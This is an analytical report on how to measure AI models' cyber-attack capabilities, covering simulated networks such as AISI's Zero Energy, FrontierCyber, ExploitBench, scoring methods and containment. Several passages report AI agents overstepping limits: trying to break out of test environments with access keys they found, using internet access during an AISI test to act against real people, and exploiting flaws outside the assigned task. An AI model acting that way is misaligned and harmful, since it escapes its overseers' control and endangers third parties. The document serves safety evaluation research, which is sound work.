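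A task's goal should be an outcome, such as control of a particular server, because a task built around one known weakness mainly tests whether the model can find the path its designers intended. Rodriguez and colleagues narrowed their single-system challenges so that a model could not get in by other means, such as stealing a password. This isolates skill at exploitation, but a test of a safety threshold should count getting in with a stolen password as a success. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, has no planted attack route.

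Realistic defences matter because, in an undefended network, an attack counts as a success even if any security team would have noticed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre sees no evidence in AISI's latest results that a model could evade a capable security team.

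The targets should also be absent from the model's training data. Solutions to many competition problems are online, and a model trained on them may be reproducing a memorized answer. Rodriguez and colleagues avoided public challenges for this reason.

Scores should reflect how far a model gets, because pass/fail scoring treats a model that stops one step short of the goal the same as one that never gets started. Results should also include the cost of the attack, because far more people can afford an attack that needs $100 of computing than one that needs $100,000. Slater wants the next benchmarks to measure effort and cost for much longer attacks.

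Finally, other evaluators should be able to repeat the test under the same conditions. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers give their models different tools and prompts, which makes their published results hard to compare.

### Where these properties conflict

The hardest conflict is between realism and repeatability. A human security team makes the test more realistic, but it reacts differently each time and learns from earlier attacks, so the last model tested faces a better defence than the first. Each run also takes up the team's time. The sample-size formula above applies to runs as well as people, so distinguishing a model that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 80% takes about 79 runs of each. If every run occupies a team for a day, the comparison takes about 158 team-days.

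An automated defender makes those runs much cheaper and keeps the defence the same from run to run. But a model might win by exploiting quirks in the software that no human team would have. A sensible compromise is to use the automated defender for most runs and human teams for a few, to check whether the model does about as well against them.

Testing on real software causes a similar problem. Maintainers fix the vulnerabilities that a test uncovers, so a later model faces a different target. An evaluator can keep the old version, but its vulnerabilities will eventually become public and enter the training data of new models. Replacing the targets avoids this, but then new results can't be compared with earlier ones.

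Graded results can also conflict with a goal defined by outcome. Milestones usually follow a route the designers expected, so a model that finds another route may get no credit until it reaches the goal. Milestones based on the access a model gains, such as control of any machine in a restricted part of the network, reduce this problem.

Realism also makes containment harder. Slater told Axios that his company's agents try to break out of their test environments, using whatever access keys they find there. Connecting a test to live systems would make it more realistic, but an escape would then have real victims.

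### Comparing models with people on tasks longer than a day

Evaluators can obtain human times for very long tasks in three ways, or they can stop using human time as the unit. The figures below are for a task of about 40 hours.

| Method | Cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Time experts on the whole task | 160 hours for four successful attempts, plus the time of everyone who fails | Too short if the evaluator ignores failed attempts |
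| Time the parts separately and add them up | About as many hours, in blocks that are easier to staff | Usually too short, because it leaves out dead ends and the choice of route |
| Ask experts to estimate | A few hours | Large errors in both directions |
| Do without human times | None | No everyday unit and no link to the old trend |

Failed attempts matter more as tasks get longer, because more people give up. Those who finish tend to be the fastest, so their times understate how long the task would take a typical expert. An evaluator can partly correct for this bias by treating an attempt abandoned after 50 hours as evidence that the task takes that person more than 50 hours. It would be cheaper to set a time limit and report how many experts reach each milestone, which would also allow a direct comparison with a model's progress.

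Adding up the geometric mean times for a task's parts also underestimates the total. If timings follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the roughly threefold spread in METR's data makes the average time for a part about 1.44 times its geometric mean. Ten parts with geometric means of 4 hours add up to 40 hours, but an expert would need 58 hours on average to do all ten. Evaluators should therefore add up ordinary averages instead.

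Estimates take little effort but are very imprecise. If they can be wrong by a factor of four either way, as in METR's data, the range covers four doublings, or 19 months of progress at AISI's latest doubling time. The error could well be larger for tasks that nobody has timed.

Human times are probably not worth the expense for a safety threshold. OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on what a model achieves, regardless of how long a person would take. The Frontier Model Forum suggests comparing a model with an earlier one as one step in deciding which models need closer scrutiny, and this comparison doesn't need human times either. Human times are most useful for measuring a long-term trend. For that purpose, the best use of a limited budget seems to be timing the parts of every task and having experts complete a few whole tasks as a check.

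### The US government's classified benchmark

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials until 1 August to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Under a separate voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.

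On 3 August the White House said it had completed the framework on time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The order does not classify the framework, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published it. In late August the NSA's deputy director declined to say which companies were taking part, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.

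People who attended briefings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of those terms. If their account is right, the framework leaves open the same questions as the companies' thresholds, and any answers are in the classified part.

Secrecy helps measurement by keeping the tasks out of training data. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that detailed offensive benchmarks could also help malicious actors improve their own systems. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from learning which exploits the government can detect. She objects that smaller companies and researchers can't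 find out what the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. They also can't check whether the strongest models have already saturated the benchmark.

Public results from other government tests may also be getting scarcer. In its *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Budd's office asked the White House about reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's civilian testing body, had been ordered to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models.

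The US standards agency NIST launched a testbed in July 2026 that evaluates models on sequestered data, which developers can't see in advance, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. A cyber benchmark could also keep its tasks secret and still publish its definition of success, its token budget, the number of distinct tasks and how many of them the best model failed.

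## Building simulated networks for long attacks

OpenAI's definition of Critical includes carrying out a whole attack on a hardened target, which no narrow task can test. The closest substitute so far is the cyber range, a simulated network in which the attacker must move from one machine to the next. A good range takes months to build and yields far fewer results than a suite of narrow tasks, so its design largely determines what an evaluator can conclude from each run.

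### The machines and the network between them

AISI started with capture-the-flag challenges because a program can grade them. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved on because these challenges differ from company networks. A typical challenge has at most a handful of Linux servers on a flat network, where every machine can contact every other, so an attacker can survey everything with one quick scan. In a company network, firewalls separate departments, many machines run Windows, and much of what an attacker finds doesn't help the attack.

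A range reproduces these features. Firewalls divide it into segments, so to reach an inner server, a model must first take over a machine that is allowed to contact that server. Some machines have no useful weaknesses. The information a model needs for one segment may be in another. Ghanem's example is a PDF on one machine that reveals the layout of another part of the network.

Software can assemble ranges automatically from a stock of known weaknesses, which takes less work than designing them by hand. But Ghanem said automatic generators handle clues like the PDF poorly, because such clues make sense only if someone has planned the network as a whole. AISI therefore planned its ranges by hand. It runs them on physical servers with a hypervisor, a program that lets one computer act as many, each with its own operating system. Containers, the lighter technology behind most capture-the-flag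 challenges, would have made it hard to include Windows or realistic monitoring.

AISI found no ready-made ranges that suited it. Most are built to train people, and they tend to demonstrate one weakness and leave the trainee little else to try. Ghanem suspected that better ones are rare because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. SpecterOps, an American security company, designed and built AISI's first two ranges, according to AISI's testimonial in the company's *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

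### Where an attempt starts and ends

AISI's first ranges start with the model already having access to one machine, so they don't test whether it could get into the network by itself, including through phishing or other ways of tricking staff. Ghanem said AISI had cut back its phishing trials because there was already good evidence for that risk.

An attempt ends when the model reaches the goal or uses up its budget. A range can check for an effect instead of a flag. For example, it can check whether data left the network or whether the model changed the behaviour of a simulated industrial controller. Ghanem considered checking for effects one of the main reasons to build ranges, because an attacker who finds a password doesn't necessarily know how to do damage with it.

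The designers can mark milestones between the start and end of an attack. If they planted the route themselves, they know every step and can count how many a model completes. AISI has also used AI graders to read the logs and report where the model got stuck, since people couldn't read the logs of hundreds or thousands of runs. The same logs help defenders by showing what an AI attacker's behaviour looks like from inside a network.

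The designers must also decide whether to connect the range to the internet. A real attacker could download tools and look up documentation, so AISI used to give models internet access. During a cyber test that AISI reported in August 2026, agents used that access to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most of its evaluations, including tighter control of internet access and live monitoring of every run. A model tested offline may do worse than it would with a real attacker's internet access, but containment justifies that loss of realism.

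### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network and has 32 steps. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has seven. Each contains an attack route that its designers built in.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the two ranges. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest, averaged 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, averaged 9.8. Larger budgets raised the scores further. The best single run reached 22 steps. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third step.

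None of the seven models finished either range, so only the milestones showed the progress from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6.

However, counting steps gives equal weight to steps that take very different amounts of time. The study estimates that an expert would need 14 hours to complete The Last Ones and about 6 hours for the 22 steps completed in the best run, so that run covered 69% of the steps but only 43% of the expert's time. The remaining ten steps would take an expert about 48 minutes each on average, compared with 16 minutes for the 22 that the model completed.

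Weighting the steps by human time would correct for this if the times were reliable. But Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, which reports AISI's April 2026 results, gives about 20 hours for the same range. Estimates that differ by 6 hours are too rough for a weighted score. It would be safer to publish the step each run reached alongside the estimated time for that step.

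An average over runs can also mislead. Blockport reports that Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps. The three finished runs account for 96 of the 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than the average of 16 for the next-best model, Opus 4.6. Most of the difference between the two models' averages therefore comes from the three finished runs. Listing where each run stopped would show this.

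In May, AISI reported better results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The success rate doubled between two versions with the same name, so a model's name alone doesn't identify what an evaluator tested.

The published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also differ. gentic.news reports an AISI result of 2 completions of The Last Ones in 10 attempts, while AISI's May post gives 3 in 10. AISI attributes the change for Mythos Preview to the newer checkpoint but doesn't explain the change for GPT-5.5. It could reflect new runs, a different model version or a grading correction, and a difference of one success in ten attempts is well within chance. Evaluators can avoid this confusion by publishing the model version and run dates with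 each score and by stating when a new score replaces an old one.

### Zero Energy, a range without a planted route

After Mythos Preview's success, AISI built a series of harder ranges. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* that the two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of these, Zero Energy. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route to the goal.

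The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, its network has separate sections for corporate work, network management, and research. Each is its own forest in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, so an attacker who controls one forest doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, and the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic. Protective software on the machines looks for malicious activity.

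SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. The NCSC's reviewers found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies on another outlet's summary.

Each model started on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux with security-testing tools. The machine had a network connection but no login for the company's systems. AISI gave the model only the goal of gaining administrative control of the Windows machines in the research section. As proof, the model had to submit the password hash of the section's main administrator account. This hash is a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can use to act as the administrator.

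The hash is a clever end condition because a program can check it as easily as a flag and a model can't guess it. It is also there because Windows needs it, so nobody has hidden it for the model to find. However, AISI lists the narrow goal as one of the test's limitations, since a model that has the hash has not yet stolen any research or kept its access for long.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, failed every time. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours.

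These runs need several copies of the network. Diario TI reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. Twelve consecutive runs at the median time would have taken nearly eight days, so AISI must have done some of them in parallel. A range for testing models shortly before release therefore needs enough hardware to run several copies at once, and a way to reset every copy to an identical state.

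If designers don't plant a route, they can't be sure that a solution exists, and until some model succeeds, a score of zero could mean that the task is impossible. The two Astra models have solved Zero Energy, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures there can't be blamed on an impossible task. The designers also have no list of steps to score, so the zero doesn't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to succeeding. Milestones based on access, such as control of a machine in each of the three sections, would have helped to measure its progress.

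AISI saw model behaviour that none of its earlier ranges had produced. According to its technical report, as quoted by Help Net Security, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. A model may have less reason to do this on a range with a planted attack route, because the designers have made sure that known techniques are enough.

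### AISI's forecast and what it made of the result

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian. He also said that the models got past the defences the first time AISI tested them. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* adds that AISI had raised its forecasts throughout the year, but progress still exceeded them.

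GPT-6 Astra came out five months after Mythos Preview first finished The Last Ones. AISI therefore took about as long to build a harder range as OpenAI took to release a model that could solve it. At that pace, a range designed to be just too hard for the best current model will probably be out of date by the time it is ready. Designers could instead build a network with protections they can switch on one at a time, and prepare the hardest settings before any model can beat the easier ones.

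AISI treats the result as a minimum because larger budgets, a better scaffold or a human guiding the model might have improved it. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It also distinguishes success in a controlled test from a real attack, in which the attacker would first have to get into a network and then avoid or outpace anyone monitoring it.

According to cursdeguvernare.ro, AISI thinks the models' behaviour supports OpenAI's decision to class both as Critical. The range matches part of OpenAI's definition of Critical, because the models had only a high-level goal and had to devise their own strategy. It is weaker evidence that they meet the requirement to carry out an attack from start to finish, because of how the attempts began.

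### Which of the limits could change the conclusion

A router configuration mistake let the models' connections pass as internal traffic. The models could reach protected services and domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI says the models had "unintentionally started the evaluation from a position of assumed compromise", although they still had no login. According to Diario TI, AISI's own review had missed the mistake.

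The result thus supports the claim that the models could go from a connection inside a hardened network to control of its most sensitive section, but not that they could break in from outside. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also holds if that model faced the same router.

The other limits matter to different degrees, depending on what someone wants to conclude.

| Condition in the test | Could it change the conclusion? |
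|---|---|
| No security team responded | Yes, for any claim about a company that watches its network |
| Credential Guard was off | Possibly, if the models took login secrets from a machine's memory |
| Patches dated from before September 2026 | Only if the models used a flaw that a later patch fixes |
| The network was small and entirely on-premises | Yes, for companies that rely on cloud services, but the direction is unclear |
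| Safeguards were disabled | No for what the models can do, yes for what a user of the public versions could do |

Credential Guard is a Windows feature that keeps login secrets in a protected part of memory. It depends on a form of virtualisation that didn't work well inside AISI's virtual machines, so AISI turned it off. The problem comes from how AISI builds its ranges, and other evaluators who nest virtual machines may have it too. They could put the few machines that need Credential Guard on separate physical hardware, but those would be slower to reset between runs. Because the goal was a login secret, I'd check the logs for this technical limit first.

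The size of the network could bias the result either way. A large company has more machines to search, but also more old systems and mistakes that an attacker can use. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

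AISI plans to strengthen the isolation of the network in the next version and to test two starting positions, one outside it and one inside. This would allow evaluators to separate getting in from what follows. If every successful attack has to pass through a foothold like the one AISI provides, then:

P(success from outside) = P(getting in) × P(success from inside)

If a model succeeds in 30% of runs that start outside the network and 90% of runs that start inside, it gets in about a third of the time, and a defender would gain most by strengthening the outer machines. If the figures were 30% and 35%, the model would get in about 86% of the time, and the inner defences would be stopping most of the attacks that fail. The calculation is approximate because a model that breaks in by itself may reach a different machine from the one AISI chose, or learn something useful on the way.

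Builders of ranges without a planted route also need to check for their own mistakes, since any of them can become the route. AISI has 23 successful runs to examine, few enough for people to read closely. If all of them depended on the router fault, fixing it could make the range much harder. If the models mostly used the fault to save time, they may soon solve the next version too.

### Several networks instead of one

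GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while the newer GPT-6 Astra always did. The difference between them was smaller on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios in which a model has to plan, adapt and recover from failures. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gives average success rates of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

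The two results are compatible. A single range shows a large difference between two models if its difficulty falls between their abilities, and none if it is too hard or too easy for both. Scores across ten scenarios of varying difficulty are less likely to jump from no successes to all successes. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes on Zero Energy were all on the same network, so they are little evidence of how it would do on others.

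CyScenarioBench also still leaves room for models to improve. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. It averaged about 66% on those nine and never solved the tenth, so a better model could score higher by becoming more reliable and by solving the last scenario. Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, publishes little about how it built the scenarios, so outsiders can't judge whether the ten are really different problems.

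*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is open to anyone. It has eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines, and 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities. The web tasks test whether a model can gain a foothold through an internet-facing application. The network tasks test whether it can get from a foothold to other machines. Some services have no vulnerability, and the model can reach many machines only through others.

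The researchers, from Fudan University in China, tested six combinations of model and scaffold with the same prompts and step limits. GPT-5.5 with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, did best, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. A separate program checked each claimed success against evidence from the running systems.

The most useful feature for other designers is the graded hints. On network tasks, a model at the hardest level gets only the address of the entry point. At the next level it also gets a map, and at the easiest it learns of specific known vulnerabilities. On web tasks, the hints identify the vulnerable pages and then the type of vulnerability on each. With more concrete hints, the success rate of GPT-5.5 with Codex rose to 33.0% on the web tasks and 46.3% on the network tasks.

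On the web tasks, the hints doubled the success rate, so failing to find the weak points was a large part of the problem. But with hints the system still failed at two thirds of the web tasks and more than half of the network tasks, so it often couldn't exploit a weakness or continue the attack even when told where to look. The 16.1% success rate without hints would not have been enough to distinguish these causes.

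Hints also let evaluators use one network to measure models of more widely varying ability. A weak model that always fails without hints may sometimes succeed with them, while a strong model can work without them. If AISI had prepared hints for Zero Energy, it could have tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol failed because it couldn't find a route or because it couldn't follow one. Because the network had no planted route, AISI could have written these hints only after the first success gave it a route to describe.

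Liu and colleagues have put their networks and data online, so other researchers can repeat the tests. However, future models may be trained on them. An evaluator could use the public networks to develop and compare methods, and keep a few private networks of similar design for the most important results. A model that does much better on the public networks was probably trained on them.

Scores on AgentCyberRange, CyScenarioBench and AISI's ranges can't be compared directly, because the tests differ in their budgets, scaffolds and definitions of success.

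### What an active defender would add

An active defender is a person or system that watches the network during an attack and responds. Without one, a model loses nothing by being slow or conspicuous. It can try thousands of passwords and switch approaches when one fails. A defender that notices the attack can isolate a machine, reset a password or block the model's route through the network, and the model may lose hours of work.

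Long attacks give a defender many chances to notice the attacker. If each step has an independent 5% chance of exposing the attacker, the chance of completing 32 steps unnoticed is 0.95^32, or 19%. At 1% per step, it is 72%. A modest difference in stealth could therefore matter more than a large difference in skill at breaking into machines, but evaluators can't measure stealth on a range without a defender.

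Some evidence suggests that stealth has improved less than other skills. Irregular also ran a set of 22 shorter challenges. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on those in network attack and vulnerability research, where GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 94% and 85%. On evasion, the two models scored 52% and 51%. GPT-6 Astra never solved two of the challenges, and both must have been evasion ones, given its perfect scores elsewhere. The set is small, but the results suggest that a range that penalises detection would be harder to saturate than one that only adds more machines.

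Time pressure would have mattered in Zero Energy too. If the protective software raised a convincing alarm two hours into a run and a security team needed four more hours to cut the attacker off, the model would have six hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, at 5 hours and 18 minutes, would have finished just in time, but its median run took more than 12 hours. According to Diario TI, Haigh expects such attacks to be detectable but warns that detection helps only if defenders react in time. The models had no reason to hurry in AISI's test and might have been faster against a defender.

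An evaluator can partly estimate how an attack would fare against a defender without including one in the test. The range can record the time of every alarm and let the attack continue. The evaluator can then calculate how many runs would have succeeded against a team that needs one, four or twelve hours to respond. Every model faces the same network, and one set of runs covers all the response times. However, this method can't show how a model would react to losing access to a machine, and models probably trigger more alarms than they would if they knew someone was watching.

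A simple automatic defender goes a step further and might, for example, isolate a machine exactly 30 minutes after a certain type of alarm. The rules are the same for every model, but the runs still diverge because an early alarm in one run removes a machine that remains available in another. Success rates will vary more and milestones may become unreachable, so the evaluator needs more runs to distinguish two models. Human defenders would add still more variation.

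The range also needs simulated staff, because a defender that isolates every machine at the slightest sign of trouble would stop almost any attack but make normal work impossible. The staff should log in, move files and occasionally make mistakes, and the evaluator should report how often the defender interrupts them. Zero Energy had no users, so almost any unusual activity in it would have come from the attacker. Adding a security team without adding users would make the defence look much better than it is.

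Few published ranges have any of this. Some of AgentCyberRange's networks contain protective software and honeypots, which are decoy systems that no legitimate user has a reason to touch. Liu and colleagues found that the models they tested altered their attacks to get past the protective software, but also triggered honeypots and left warning signs. Under their design principles, defences can include an operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour. Other researchers have begun to set AI attackers against AI defenders on simulated networks.

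AISI said in May 2026 that it was adding active defences to its ranges. Seven months later, Zero Energy had automated protection but nobody to respond to its alarms, and no published evaluation of a leading model appears to have used a human security team throughout. Recording the alarms would be an easy first addition to the next version, since the protective software is already in place, and the results would show whether a responding defender is worth the extra runs.

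## Setting goals on real software with no known answer

AISI's designers chose every machine in Zero Energy and decided how to protect it. If the target is a phone, database or browser that people already use, nobody knows in advance how an attacker could break into it, or whether anyone could. Tests on such targets can be hard enough for models that find designed tasks too easy, but the results are harder to interpret without a known solution to compare them with.

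### Why known and planted flaws fall short

The easiest way to test models on real software is to use flaws that someone has already found. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) contains 1,507 of them from 188 software projects. BountyBench, from the Stanford AI Lab, uses 40 flaws for which security researchers had received bounties. Because the evaluator knows that each flaw exists, a failure counts against the model.

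But maintainers usually publish the fix for a flaw, and researchers often publish an account of the attack. A model may have seen both in training, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a clear case. Evaluators gave GPT-6 Astra the description and fix for a 2023 flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model failed to build a working attack on that flaw, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used it to run its own code. This success was not evidence that the model could exploit the flaw in the task.

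Planting new flaws avoids contamination, but it limits the difficulty to what the designers can think of, so a model that solves every task may be capable of much more.

A third option is to let the model search for unknown flaws in live software. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that this isn't a benchmark, since the result depends on the evaluator's choice of software, the timing, the tools, and luck. Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack, because the faulty code may never run in a normal installation or may be out of an attacker's reach.

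### How FrontierCyber works

In June 2026, after six months' work, Irregular published FrontierCyber, an attempt to make this kind of discovery repeatable. Each challenge specifies the system, the goal and the starting position, but not how to reach the goal.

The evaluator first chooses a real system. The suite includes physical phones and routers, databases such as PostgreSQL and Redis, and software libraries that process images and video. These systems keep their normal defences where the test environment supports them. Irregular sets up the software as companies use it. For example, an image library runs inside a service that processes files, so a successful attack shows a flaw that an outsider could reach. One extra app or browser extension can open or close an attack route, so the evaluator has to record the whole setup.

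The next step is to set the goal, a security outcome such as reading a file in a phone's Downloads folder from an app with no special permissions. In one of the more demanding challenges, the model can only send the phone a text message, and it must gain access that survives a restart. The evaluator hides a flag that becomes readable only when the model achieves the goal. The configuration then sets what the model starts with, including its tools, login details, information about the target, and time or token budget.

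According to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key*, open challenges don't come with a difficulty rating as planted flaws do. Irregular therefore predicts the difficulty before any model runs. It bases the prediction on the programming language, how much of the code the model can see, how closely people have examined the code, how often they have found flaws in it, how many steps an attack would probably need and how strong the defences are. For a phone, Irregular starts from the most similar software, such as a browser, and multiplies that software's score by factors for the entry point, the goal and the device's settings. It uses the result to rate each challenge Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite.

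To detect partial progress, the evaluator plants markers that a model could see only by getting past a defence. For example, Irregular installs an app with a unique name on a phone. A browser should not be able to find out which other apps are installed, so if the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably found a flaw in the browser's restrictions, even if it never reaches the goal. Unlike the numbered steps of The Last Ones, these markers don't require the evaluator to know a route to the goal.

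After the run, a program checks whether the model fully solved the challenge. Experts examine partial results and judge which weaknesses the model found and how it used them. An AI grader helps them read the records, using standards drawn from expert-graded examples, but it can't mark a challenge as solved.

Finally, Irregular ties every result to a dated snapshot, which lists the challenges, software versions, goals, configurations and scoring rules. Irregular warns against comparing a June run of one model with a September run of another, even on the same snapshot, because a flaw that was secret in June may be public by September.

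### Results for two OpenAI models

In September 2026, Irregular reported that on one snapshot of 226 challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI says the Elite band has only seven challenges. By the earlier formula, failing all seven is compatible with a true success rate of up to 41%, so the score of zero is weak evidence of a limit on capability.

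GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. One was in a widely used open-source database and let the model run its own code with the privileges of the database server. Another, on an up-to-date phone, let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. A third was in a browser's JavaScript engine. For that challenge, Irregular had turned off the browser's content sandbox, which limits the damage from such flaws. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Readers therefore need to know which defences were on for each challenge. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

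Not all of the 86 solved challenges are new discoveries, because some FrontierCyber challenges use old software versions with known flaws to test whether a model can turn one into a working attack. Irregular identifies these challenges in its design but doesn't separate them in the September totals. Training data that covered the known flaws could have helped models solve them, so future reports should score these challenges separately from the rest.

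The same model can also score differently on different snapshots. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or 10%, but the model's later score, in September, was 15%. New challenges, software updates or a different scaffold could explain the difference, so evaluators can't treat the two figures as a trend unless they find a way to link snapshots.

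Irregular also has commercial ties to the companies whose models it tests. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as partners that use its evaluations. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the September tests and thanked it in the report. It isn't obvious which way this would bias the results, because OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra's cyber scores both as an achievement and as a reason for stronger safeguards. Irregular benefits if developers believe that older tests are no longer useful. Its challenges are private, so outsiders can't repeat the runs unless, like a government institute might, they have access to the same snapshot.

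### Do the bands measure difficulty?

GPT-5.6 Sol's success rates rose slightly from Easy to Hard. GPT-6 Astra's fell sharply from Easy to Medium, then rose by nine percentage points from Medium to Hard. If the bands measured difficulty for AI models, both models' rates would have fallen from each band to the next.

Chance could explain that rise. The published totals and percentages fit a suite of 43 Easy, 107 Medium, 69 Hard and 7 Elite challenges, although other splits fit too. With this split, the nine-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's Medium and Hard rates has a standard error of about seven points, while its drop from Easy to Medium is almost four standard errors. The results support the boundary between Easy and the rest for one of the two models, but they provide no evidence that the Hard challenges are harder than the Medium ones.

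The predictions themselves may also be unreliable. Several of the features probably describe what is hard for people. Reading a large amount of obscure code takes a person weeks but may be easy for a model. The suite also combines the same systems with different goals, so exploiting a single flaw could solve several challenges. If a few such flaws affected challenges in the Hard band, they would raise its success rate, and the real uncertainty would be larger than the standard error.

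GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, so at least that many were solvable. A lack of flaws in the Easy systems therefore can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on them.

Irregular sensibly plans to correct its predictions using the results. But if it moves challenges to a higher band because models failed them, success rates will automatically be lower in higher bands. The corrected bands need to be tested on models that weren't used in the correction, preferably from another developer. Until then, it is safer to compare two models by the number of challenges each solved than by the highest band each reached.

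### Tests rebuilt from recent vulnerabilities

An easier way to limit contamination is to keep using known flaws but regularly replace them with ones published after the model's training data ends. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine V8. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description and the fix, and has 300 turns to build an attack. Sixteen checkpoints record its progress, from running the faulty code, through reading and writing memory it shouldn't be able to reach, to running its own code. The grader uses new random values for every check, so a model can't pass by claiming success or repeating an old answer. V8's normal protections are on, but the target is the engine alone rather than a complete browser.

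When ExploitBench came out in May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the eight publicly available models did so on any flaw under the same conditions, though GPT-5.5 did on one when it used OpenAI's own coding tool. Anthropic had found earlier public exploit benchmarks too easy to measure Mythos Preview, and ExploitBench also became too easy after about four months. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 100% for the new model, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

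OpenAI warned that contamination might have inflated these scores and built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's training data ended. On this version, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. The 300-turn limit lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score, which rose to 11.5% with fewer restrictions. During the test, GPT-6 Astra also found and used two zero-days that weren't part of the task.

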